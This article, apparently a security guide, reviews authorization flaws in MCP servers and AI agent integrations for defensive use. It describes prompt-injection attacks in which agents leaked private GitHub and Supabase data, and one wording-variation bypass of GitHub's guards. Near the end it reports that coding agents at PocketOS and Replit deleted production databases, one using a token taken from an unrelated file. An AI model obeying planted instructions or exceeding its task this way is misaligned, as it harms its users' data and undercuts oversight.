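Only the last of these keeps callers apart. The researchers built a program called MCPAuthChecker to find out which servers do this. It first finds the points where a request for a tool starts running the server's code, which is difficult because developers register tools in many different ways. It then follows the code from each point to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Finally, if the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server, calls the tool and records whether the call succeeds without a fresh authorization.

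The study reports insecure authorization in 2,846 servers (46.4%), meaning it was missing, saved or reused across calls. Even among the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars in the study's breakdown, the program rated only 23 as secure, although 66 is a small group.

The 46.4% needs some unpacking. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers, and all 2,846 insecure ones appear to be among them, which would make the share about 53%. The study doesn't explain the difference. Its three insecure classes also overlap, so their counts add up to more than 2,846:

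| Class in the breakdown | Servers |
|---|---:|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| Authorization obtained once, then saved | 242 |
| Checks during the call that rely on saved state or may not cover every call | 1,639 |

The largest class is the vaguest because it includes both servers that sometimes skip a check, which are clearly at fault, and servers that keep a login in memory for their only user, which may be working as intended. The count of servers without any check is more reliable, at 1,279, or about 21% of the full sample.

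A missing check isn't a defect when the host starts the server on the user's own machine and nothing else can contact it, because the user's login to the machine already restricts access. The researchers assumed that an attacker could send calls to a server that a legitimate user had already authorized. They tested servers on their own equipment, not deployed systems, so they measured how many servers would be unsafe to share rather than how many are currently open to strangers.

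In an evaluation based on 100 randomly chosen projects, the program detected 92.3% of authorization in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. When it misses a real check, a secure server can look unsafe, which would raise the total. The live test, as the study describes it, shows whether a later call needs new authorization, which doesn't quite show that a different caller would get through.

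In a smaller check, the researchers examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight (about 9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of the eight, and the developers of a third had fixed theirs. The 9% is far below 46.4%, but this check looked for a narrower and more severe problem.

The study shows that a reviewer can't assume a server separates its callers, though it doesn't show that half of all MCP connections are open to strangers. Checking this becomes urgent when somebody moves a server from a laptop to a shared address.

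Huang and colleagues recommend tying the user's token and the caller's identity to a session when the client first connects. The current revision of MCP removes sessions, so a server that follows it must identify the caller on every request. Their sample code compares a name the client supplies with a stored one. That would catch an accidental mix-up but not a caller who gives a false name, so a real server needs proof of identity instead.

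### Asana: data across organizations

Asana's MCP server had a fault of this general kind in its first weeks, even though Asana built the server and controlled both the API and the data. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers, says Asana released the server on May 1, 2025. Asana discovered the bug on June 4.

The cause is only partly public. Asana's quarterly report from mid-2025 describes a flaw in how the company implemented its MCP feature, and the customer notice describes a bug in its code. Adversa AI, a security vendor, says more specifically that the server reused saved answers without rechecking which organization the new request came from. That would fit the symptoms, but Asana's statements don't confirm it.

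The bug in Asana's MCP server could have shown one organization's information to MCP users in another. According to the notice, this information was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, a figure Asana gave to another outlet. Asana notified every customer with a user of the MCP server, so the figure may well count possible exposures rather than confirmed ones.

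Asana took the server offline on June 4 and corrected the code. According to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana's public status page described the outage as maintenance on June 5 and first mentioned a bug on June 16, the day Asana notified customers. Asana brought the server back online on June 17 and left customers to reconnect manually, so that each could decide when to resume.

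Accounts differ on whether any data leaked. TechRadar wrote that the platform had been leaking data for a month. Asana said only that the bug could have exposed information, and that no hack or malicious activity was involved. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organization's data. The one-month figure assumes that the bug was there from the first release, which UpGuard considers likely.

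Customers couldn't determine this from their own records and had to ask Asana for their MCP users' logs and metadata. Asana also asked them to review what they had accessed and delete anything belonging to someone else. Before connecting an agent to a hosted server, a company should find out which logs it can get and how long the provider keeps them.

### ServiceNow: agents behind an older chatbot

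ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use for IT requests, staff records and similar work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let someone without an account act as any ServiceNow user whose email address they knew.

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, matches each message to a workflow that a developer has written in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams through an API. The API has to confirm that each message comes from an approved integration, which it does using a stored secret. It also has to identify which ServiceNow user wrote the message, and a feature called auto-linking can do this by matching the writer to an account.

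ServiceNow later added AI agents and connected them to this same chatbot interface. AppOmni found two faults in the new connections. ServiceNow had shipped them with the same secret for every customer, so the secret couldn't show which organization a message came from. The auto-linking also accepted an email address as proof of identity, without requiring a password or a second login step.

According to AppOmni, these faults alone carried fairly little risk, because the old chatbot could do only what its workflows allowed. The agents increased the risk. ServiceNow had built a newer interface for them that required a login, but it fed requests into the same chatbot system, and the older interface could reach the agents without that login. One example agent ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table. In a demonstration, AppOmni used the flaw to obtain a new administrator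 account.

The API checked the wrong person's permissions. The system treated the outsider as the user with that email address and allowed whatever that user could do. The condition from Siu and colleagues would not detect the problem, because that user did have permission. Any log that relied on the same identity would record the victim as the caller.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run their own. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), became public on January 12, 2026.

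AppOmni lists the agent software as vulnerable from version 5.0.24, while MITRE's entry starts at 5.0.26. The difference could matter to customers who run their own systems. It is safer for anyone on the versions in between to assume the earlier number is right and upgrade.

How severe the flaw seems depends partly on which part of it is emphasized. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni, which sells security for this kind of software, calls it "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The Hacker News found no evidence that attackers had used it, and the US cybersecurity agency's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists exploitation as "none". ServiceNow's advisory describes an impersonation flaw, while AppOmni stresses the agents. Both descriptions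 are accurate, since weak identity checks let an outsider in and the agents determined how much damage that outsider could do.

AppOmni also warns that the patch doesn't fix every insecure connection that customers may have configured themselves. It recommends requiring a second login step when linking accounts, approving agents before use and removing unneeded ones. AppOmni found that any active agent could run if the user had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed it to a channel, which many people had assumed was required. An inventory should therefore include active agents that nobody has deployed.

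### Questions for the code and the logs

A reviewer can answer most of the following questions by reading the code that builds the API request and the code that receives calls.

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the credential on the outgoing request come from? | The server loads one token at start-up, and several people can reach the server |
| What ties that credential to the current caller? | Nothing, or a name that the client supplies |
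| What proves who the user is? | An email address or user number in the message or in a tool's inputs |
| Do different installations use different secrets? | The same secret ships with every copy |
| Does the server save API answers, and for whom? | It looks them up by the question alone, without the user and organization |
| Can callers reach the same tools another way? | An older interface reaches them with a weaker login |

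If the server's code isn't available, the reviewer can ask the provider the same questions. If the provider answers "We use OAuth," the reviewer still needs to know which connection OAuth protects and whose token reaches the API.

Reading the code may not reveal a mix-up between users, so it's worth testing with two accounts that the reviewer controls. Only one account has permission to open a certain test record. That account requests the record through the agent, and the other makes the same request immediately afterwards. The server should refuse the second request. If it returns the record, it may be using a shared credential, a saved login or a saved answer. If the service hosts several organizations, the accounts should belong to different test organizations, because a test within one organization could miss a fault like Asana's.

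The reviewer should also test the logs by picking a change the agent made last week and trying to trace it from the API's own log entry to the person who asked for it and the conversation in which they asked. The test fails if the trail ends at a bot's name with no matching entry in the adapter's log, or at the name of an employee who was on leave that day. In either case, the company won't be able to establish who was responsible after a serious incident, and it should fix the logging before it gives the agent any tools that write or delete.

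## Checking whether an outsider can borrow the agent's access

A connection can apply the right employee's permissions to every call and still serve an outsider. This can happen in two different ways, both of which security writers call a confused deputy.

An outsider can borrow the agent's access in two ways. The first is through a login flaw, where a user allows one program to use their account and an MCP server treats this as permission for another program, which belongs to an attacker. The attacker gets a working token and no longer needs the user's agent. The second is prompt injection, where the attacker never gets a token but writes text that the agent reads and acts on with its owner's access. Correct login code fixes only the login flaw, so a reviewer has to check for both.

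### Consent that carries over to another program

The security guidance from Model Context Protocol describes the login flaw in a "proxy server", an MCP server that stands between many MCP clients and one outside service. Suppose a company runs such a server for a project-management service. The server connects to the service as a single application with a fixed ID, whichever AI program the user has. It also lets each AI program register with it automatically and gives each one its own ID, a process called dynamic client registration. Developers like this process because they can't list every editor and desktop assistant in advance.

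A user connects their code editor through the server. The service shows a consent page, the user agrees, and the service stores a cookie in the browser to record that the user has approved this application. Later, an attacker registers a program with the server and persuades the user to open a link that starts a login for it. The service recognises the application and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The server then sends a one-time code to the return address the attacker registered. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the service as that user.

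The user had approved the server acting for their editor, but the service recorded only that they had approved the server. Like Hardy's compiler, the server cannot identify whose authority it is using.

The guidance lists four conditions, and the attack needs all of them:

- The server uses one fixed ID with the outside service.
- The server lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The outside service remembers consent in a cookie.
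- The server doesn't ask for consent separately for each client.

The last condition is usually the easiest for the server's developer to change. The guidance requires the server to show its own consent page before sending the user to the outside service, and to store the user's answer for that client only. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address. The return address probably matters most, because a program that registers itself can use a familiar name. The current MCP revision deprecates dynamic registration, but the attack still works against proxy servers that support dynamic registration.

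The same guidance covers a related problem that arises because MCP no longer has sessions. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client a "handle" for it, and the client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool input. If the server accepts any valid handle without checking who sent it, anyone who obtains or guesses one can use another person's cart. The guidance recommends tying each handle to a user ID from a verified token.

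An outsider can sometimes reach even a server running on a laptop. If the server listens on a network port, a malicious web page may be able to contact it through the user's browser. The guidance recommends connecting the host directly to the server, or requiring a token if the server has to use a port.

### Why the rules forbid token passthrough

MCP's rules forbid token passthrough, in which the client sends the server a token meant for the API and the server forwards it. This shortcut is tempting because each employee's call reaches the API under that employee's own permissions, as the previous section recommended, and the server needs almost no login code.

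The shortcut contains two mistakes. The server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, and then passes the token to the API unchanged. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to state which server a token is for, and servers to check that the tokens they receive were issued for them.

Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for the ban. If the same token works at the server and the API, a client can call the API directly and bypass any rate limits or request checks in the server. If the server can't read the token, it can't tell its clients apart. The API's log may also attribute requests to the wrong program. Someone who steals a token from one service can use it at any other service that accepts it.

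Token passthrough doesn't by itself give the user more permissions at the API. If the wrapper has no checks of its own, the immediate harm may be small. But according to the guidance, a server that starts as a plain proxy may need controls later, and separate tokens make them easier to add.

The ban applies to tokens that clients send. A server that uses an API key its operator supplied in advance isn't passing tokens through, though it may have the shared-credential problems described earlier. Instead of forwarding a client's token, a server is allowed to get a separate token for the API through Token Exchange or a second OAuth login.

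### What strangers can reach on the internet

Zhou and colleagues measured how remote MCP servers handle logins. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each an opening MCP message. Of these, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of those by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

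| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Unlike the study of caller identity confusion, this one examined running servers, and strangers can connect to these 3,233. The researchers sampled an unreported number of them, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

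The 40.55% figure therefore measures how often servers lack a login, not how often companies leak data. It also leaves out servers behind firewalls and on private networks, which presumably include many company servers.

The study's best-known result concerns OAuth. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. These 119 are what remained of the 2,428 after several rounds of selection:

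| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Servers that use OAuth | | 2,428 |
| Keep those that advertise dynamic client registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Remove duplicates | 387 | 731 |
| Remove servers that turned out to need no login | 32 | 699 |
| Remove servers the researchers couldn't test | 573 | 126 |
| Remove servers that completed the login without the user | 7 | 119 |

The researchers kept only servers with dynamic registration because each of the others would have needed manual setup. This choice strongly affects the result, since the most common flaw was in dynamic registration itself. More than half of the servers in the OAuth group lacked that feature and so can't have the flaw.

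The 573 untestable servers probably bias the result in the same direction. Of these, 316 had strict company access controls, which kept the researchers out and would also stop many attackers. Another 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 didn't support registration after all. So the finding that every tested server had a flaw applies to servers that let a stranger register and log in. The 119 tested servers are about one in twenty of the OAuth servers, and the study doesn't show how many of the rest have flaws.

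These are the flaws it found:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---:|
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 |
| The client can omit or weaken PKCE, a check that ties the one-time code to the program that began the login | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The login accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| The login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
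| The server requires PKCE from its clients but doesn't use it with the outside service | 12 |
| An attacker can alter the return address inside data sent to the outside service | 7 |
| A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that protects against forged logins is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, but the study gives a total of 325 and doesn't explain the difference. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand, rejecting 54 of their program's 379 alerts.

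The flaws differ a lot in severity. A server that accepts unknown programs has to accept some return addresses it has never seen, so accepting any return address is less serious than it sounds. An attacker still needs the user to open a link and, usually, to approve the request. The danger is much greater if the consent page hides where the access is going, as it did on 72 servers. The study doesn't report how many servers had both flaws.

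PKCE helps when someone intercepts the code from a login that the user's own program started. It probably helps less when an attacker starts the login, because the attacker can supply their own PKCE value. Requiring PKCE everywhere would fix the second most common flaw but not the most common one.

Zhou and colleagues describe three ways to combine flaws into a full account takeover, affecting servers for error monitoring, database management and shared documents. They stopped before taking over any real user's account and confirmed the consequences in controlled environments. Nine of the flaws they reported received CVE IDs, the identifiers used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Seven concern open registration, and one seems to be for the customer database that had no login.

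The study doesn't show how many servers have the consent problem described in the official guidance. It found that 81 of the 119 servers passed users on to an outside service, but the researchers didn't report which of those services skip the consent page for a returning user. A reviewer can test a server for the problem with two MCP clients and one account. After the account has approved the first client, the second should still trigger a consent page that shows the second client's name and return address.

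### Text that the agent reads and acts on

An attacker who uses prompt injection needs none of these login flaws, because the agent's owner has already logged in correctly.

The programmer Simon Willison popularised a test for when injected text can cause a leak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three kinds of access that are dangerous together: private data, content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. They are dangerous because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell whose instructions should take priority.

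The reviewer can add this test to the inventory of tools by recording whether each tool can return text written by outsiders, whether it can read private data, and whether it can put data where an outsider can see it. Posting a public comment counts as the third ability, and so does requesting a web address. If the tools connected to one agent have all three abilities between them, data can leak even though each tool works as intended.

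The test covers only leaks. Injected text can still make an agent delete something if the agent has a tool for deleting, even if it has no access to private data.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can usually post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. The security company Invariant Labs used this to show how a single MCP server can supply all three kinds of access.

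Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official server. The user's account had one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue containing hidden instructions on the public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The pull request included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

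The demonstration used one model and repositories created for the purpose, and Invariant Labs gives no success rate. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

Invariant Labs rightly concludes that the server's code was not at fault, since the server did what the agent asked with access the user had granted. Its conclusion that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing the server goes a little too far. A server can't make a model ignore an instruction, but it can prevent the model from seeing the instruction or limit what the agent can do afterwards.

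GitHub has since added several measures of this kind:

- GitHub (2025) began blocking passwords, keys and similar secrets that it detects in tool calls involving public repositories. A salary or a relocation plan isn't a secret in this sense, so this would probably not have stopped the demonstration.
- GitHub (2025) started to remove invisible characters and other concealed text from issues and pull requests by default. Instructions in ordinary visible sentences remain.
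- The same December announcement introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds public issues and comments by people who can't change the repository's code.

Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstrated attack if the user had switched it on, because a stranger wrote the issue. But many useful jobs involve reading what strangers write. According to GitHub's documentation, a team with other safety controls may switch the mode off for jobs such as sorting new issues, detecting spam and planning work. The mode also doesn't filter private repositories, so hostile text that an employee copies into one still reaches the agent.

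A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a flaw in this safeguard. When several users shared one copy of the server over a network, lockdown mode kept the first user's login and used that person's credentials to run its checks for everyone else.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and to one repository per session. Either limit would have prevented this leak. The session rule also blocks legitimate work across repositories, and it wouldn't help if the hostile text and the private data were in the same repository. Invariant Labs sells the software it recommends for enforcing the rule, but a token limited to the public repository would have protected the private ones without that software.

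### The Supabase demonstration

The other well-known demonstration of 2025 used Supabase, which provides databases for apps and an MCP server that lets an agent query them. The security firm General Analysis set up a support system that stored customers' messages, including the hostile text, in the same database as a private table of access tokens.

A developer asked the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to copy a private table into the ticket's message thread, where the customer who wrote the ticket could read it. Willison notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the Supabase MCP server, like GitHub's, supplied all three dangerous kinds of access on its own.

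Supabase's row-level security rules, which decide which rows of a table each user may read or change, would normally have kept the customer away from the tokens. But the agent connected under a privileged role that bypasses those rules, so it could open the private table.

In the first of Supabase's two replies, one of its engineers wrote on Hacker News that the company had added mitigations a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only access, and the server wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions in the data. The engineer said the published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models, but still described prompt injection as "generally an unsolved problem". The engineer also complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered its messages.

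In the other reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also acknowledged that its warnings to the model and its experiments with detection software had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Even if known attacks fail in tests, an attack with new wording may still succeed.

Supabase was less convincing when it denied that MCP bypasses row-level security. It said the rules "remain fully enforced", then acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. The database applied its rules correctly, but they exempt the privileged role, so they did not protect the private table from this agent.

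The post's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers. This is good advice for a developer testing an app, and following it would have made the leak harmless, but it doesn't suit an agent that answers real support tickets. According to the post, many people who use AI to build apps also develop directly on production databases, so Supabase can't expect advice alone to protect them.

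The server, the model and the setup all contributed to both leaks. The servers gave the models outsiders' text along with tools that could reach private data. The models followed instructions that their users hadn't given. The setups granted more access than listing issues or tickets required, and this is the easiest part for a company to fix. But it seems unfair to blame only the user for the setup, because vendors choose the defaults. Under Supabase's instructions, users still have to switch on read-only mode.

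### What read-only mode and project limits prevent

According to Supabase, read-only mode runs database queries under an account that can't write and disables the other tools that make changes. Project limits restrict the agent to one Supabase project. The two demonstrations show why neither setting is always enough. The following table is inferred from how the attacks worked, not from separate tests.

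| Safeguard | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Stops the public pull request, but the agent can still read private repositories | Stops the copy into the ticket, but the agent can still read the private table |
| Limit to one repository or project | Stops the leak if the private data is in another repository | Doesn't stop the leak, because the tickets and tokens share a project |
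| Hiding text by outsiders | Stops the leak if the job doesn't need that text | Makes the job impossible, because the user asked for customers' tickets |
| Approval of every call | Works if the user reads the calls and recognises the strange one | The same |

Read-only mode prevents injected text from making the agent change data on the server or send data out through it. But if the same agent can send email, open web pages or run commands, it can still read the private table through the read-only server and send the contents out another way. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern in read-only mode.

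A project limit is useful when it separates hostile text from private data. The reviewer therefore needs to know where each is stored, as well as whether the limit is on.

Approval depends on people paying attention. Supabase recommends keeping it on but warns that users will tire of it and that part of a call may be off the screen. An agent that runs automatically may have nobody to approve its calls.

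Commenters on Hacker News proposed changing the agent's design instead. One suggested having a model with no database access read the tickets and a separate model run the queries, with ordinary code checking what passes between them. Supabase's September post similarly recommends CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses actions.

Another commenter suggested that once an agent has read someone's text, it should be limited to what both it and that person may access. After reading a stranger's issue on GitHub, the agent could open only public repositories. This would have stopped both leaks, and it applies the earlier test for borrowed permissions to whoever wrote the text as well as to the user. But a support agent could no longer look up internal notes while handling a customer's ticket, which is often the reason for having the agent. The commenter expected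 such a system to be very hard to get right.

### Newer models and the missing success rate

Two accounts from July 2026 suggest that the problem remains, even though models have improved a great deal since these demonstrations.

Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. The agent in the test could read every repository in an organization and post public comments. Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. When an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and published it in a comment. The attacker needed no access to the organization, and no employee had to ask the agent for anything.

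Levi got past GitHub's built-in protections against this by varying the text until a small change in wording worked. The job involved reading an issue and replying to it, so it resembles the jobs for which GitHub, in its documentation, accepts leaving lockdown mode off.

Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports a similar problem in Microsoft's software development service, where hidden instructions could lead a coding agent to sensitive data that the developer had permission to read.

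These accounts show that the attack is still possible, but not how often it succeeds, because a successful demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed. The rate matters because an attacker can often try again with almost no effort or expense. If hostile text works with probability *p* each time an agent reads it, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since the same text may fail every time on the same model, but an attacker can change the text, as Levi did.

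A company can measure how often its own agent follows planted instructions by placing a harmless one in a test account and running the same job many times. Even if the agent never follows it in 100 independent runs, the true rate for that text could plausibly be as high as 3%, and the test shows little about other wordings. A low rate is a good reason to prefer one model over another, but it doesn't justify giving an agent access to private data that its job doesn't require.

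### A valid token and an invalid payment

Injected text can cause leaks, and it can also affect actions that the user did ask for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. They treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization, not just as a weakness of language models.

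Suppose a finance employee tells an agent to pay this month's approved invoices. One invoice comes from a regular supplier whose email account an attacker has taken over. The amount is correct, but the invoice lists a new bank account, with a note to use it from now on. The agent reads the invoice and sends the money to the new account.

The payment passes the API's checks because the token is genuine and belongs to an employee who may make payments, the amount is below the employee's limit, and the account number is valid. Although the employee agreed to pay the supplier, nobody with authority agreed to change the supplier's bank details.

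Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call as a combination of seven elements. For this payment, the API receives only some of them:

| Element | In this example | What the API receives |
|---|---|---|
| Who passed authority to whom | The employee asked the agent, which called the payment tool | The token's owner |
| Operation | Make a payment | The operation |
| Target | The payment service | The target |
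| Inputs | The amount and the new account number | Both |
| Delegated scope | Approved invoices, paid to known suppliers | The token's scope, which allows any payment below the limit |
| Context | This month's payment run | The time of the call |
| Origin of the content | The account number came from an outsider's document | Nothing |

The delegated scope and the origin of the content reveal the fraud. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking, each time an agent calls a tool, who delegated the authority and where the content behind the call came from. Tracking the origin of every piece of text is difficult once a model has summarised or combined several documents, but in a narrow case like this one, ordinary code can do much of the checking.

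A task-level payment tool could accept only an invoice number from the model. Its code would look up the amount in the approved invoice and the account number in the company's supplier records, and block a second payment for the same invoice. Text in an invoice could then no longer change where the money goes. It might still cause the agent to pay a genuine invoice early, and the protection would fail if another tool let the agent edit the supplier records.

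## Finding operations that destroy data and making them reversible

An agent can destroy data through an API that works as documented, with no outsider involved. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

### One deletion at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

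The agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the production database, with a single command-line request that took about nine seconds.

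The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this shouldn't have been possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

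On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Cooper said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before anyone at Railway who could restore the data took up the case.

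The agent called Railway's API without an MCP server or any other adapter, but a thin adapter makes the same call. With a similar token, the community server's `volume_delete` tool described earlier would have destroyed the volume just as quickly.

### The dashboard had an undo and the API didn't

A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, its website for managing projects, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In a soft delete like this, the service hides or marks the data and removes it only after a set period. A deletion through the API ran immediately and the caller couldn't undo it, as Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

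Railway had documented this difference. A copy of its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from ten days before the incident warned that the operation would permanently delete the volume and all its data. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a customer who ran into the same difference shortly before the incident. On April 13, the customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached to it at the same location. The customer deleted one through the API, and it turned out to be the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions in the dashboard.

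But a customer could easily have missed the difference. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025), which introduced the undo in August 2025, said that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly" and didn't mention an exception for the API. Anyone who had read it or tried a deletion in the dashboard could reasonably have expected the API to work the same way. A reviewer should therefore look up each destructive operation in the API's documentation, then try it through the API on a volume that contains nothing of value.

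Railway closed the gap within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour period. In a reply to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway explains that it changed the operation the agent had called. This fixed the problem for every adapter and script without changes to any of them. Two support threads from August 2026 suggest that the fix works, since both customers deleted volumes through the API and Railway kept the data for 48 hours.

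### Two accounts of the backups

Crane and Railway disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one deletion destroyed both. He cited a line in Railway's documentation that says wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own.

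The recovery shows that the data still existed somewhere, which Crane couldn't have known when he wrote his post, but he may still have been right about where the ordinary backups were. Cooper told ABC News that Railway keeps both kinds of backup, but Leib doesn't report which kind the company used to restore the data.

Railway's documentation is closer to Crane's version. Its *Backups* page still says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for a common type of database, says that only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a project or volume. Neither page mentions disaster backups. A customer had raised the same concern well before the incident in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, and the suggested workaround was to keep a copy offsite.

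Other customers who lost data got less help, at least in public. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 had asked for any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure, and the employee who replied didn't offer one. According to an automated reply in a later thread, *Volume data loss*, Railway had no automatic snapshots for restoring another customer's data. That case is somewhat different because the volume was intact and only the tables inside it were empty. A company would still be unwise to rely on disaster backups that it can't see, test or restore itself.

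### Blaming the agent or the permissions

The agent went beyond its task. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, as Crane and Abdelwahab agree. It also looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and deleted the volume without checking which environment the volume belonged to. According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules should have prevented this.

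The agent's own explanation is the most widely quoted evidence against it, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it isn't a reliable record of what led to the action. When Crane asked for the explanation, the agent listed rules it said it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The rule it quoted about destructive commands also refers specifically to git, a program for managing versions of code, so it didn't strictly cover a request to Railway.

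Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands, which would affect how much blame Cursor deserves. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

The evidence against the permissions and the API is firmer. A token meant for domain names could delete production data, although Railway offered narrower tokens. The API required no confirmation and allowed no undo. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 reported doing it themselves, which suggests that the API was dangerous for people too. Crane mostly criticized Railway's design, but he later accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

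*Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did*, from the identity security industry group IDSA, takes this argument furthest. It calls the model "incidental" and says that an inexperienced intern or a tired developer with the same token could have caused the same loss. That is true of the deletion but less true of the events that led to it, because an ordinary deployment script doesn't search through files for a token when its own credential fails. IDSA points out that agents do this, and recommends finding such secrets before an agent does.

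The permissions explain the size of the loss better than the agent's behaviour does, and a company can change them without waiting for a better model. But the agent's behaviour matters for the review, because it means that any token in a file the agent can read counts as available to the agent, even if nobody connected the token to a tool.

### Replit and the July 2026 database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a development platform. He reported that the agent deleted the app's production database after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent had access to the database through Replit's own platform, so it didn't need a stray token or an outside adapter. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he tried and recovered the data. Replit then announced that it would separate development databases from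 production ones. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that the security organization OWASP lists the case among agent failures that involved no attacker.

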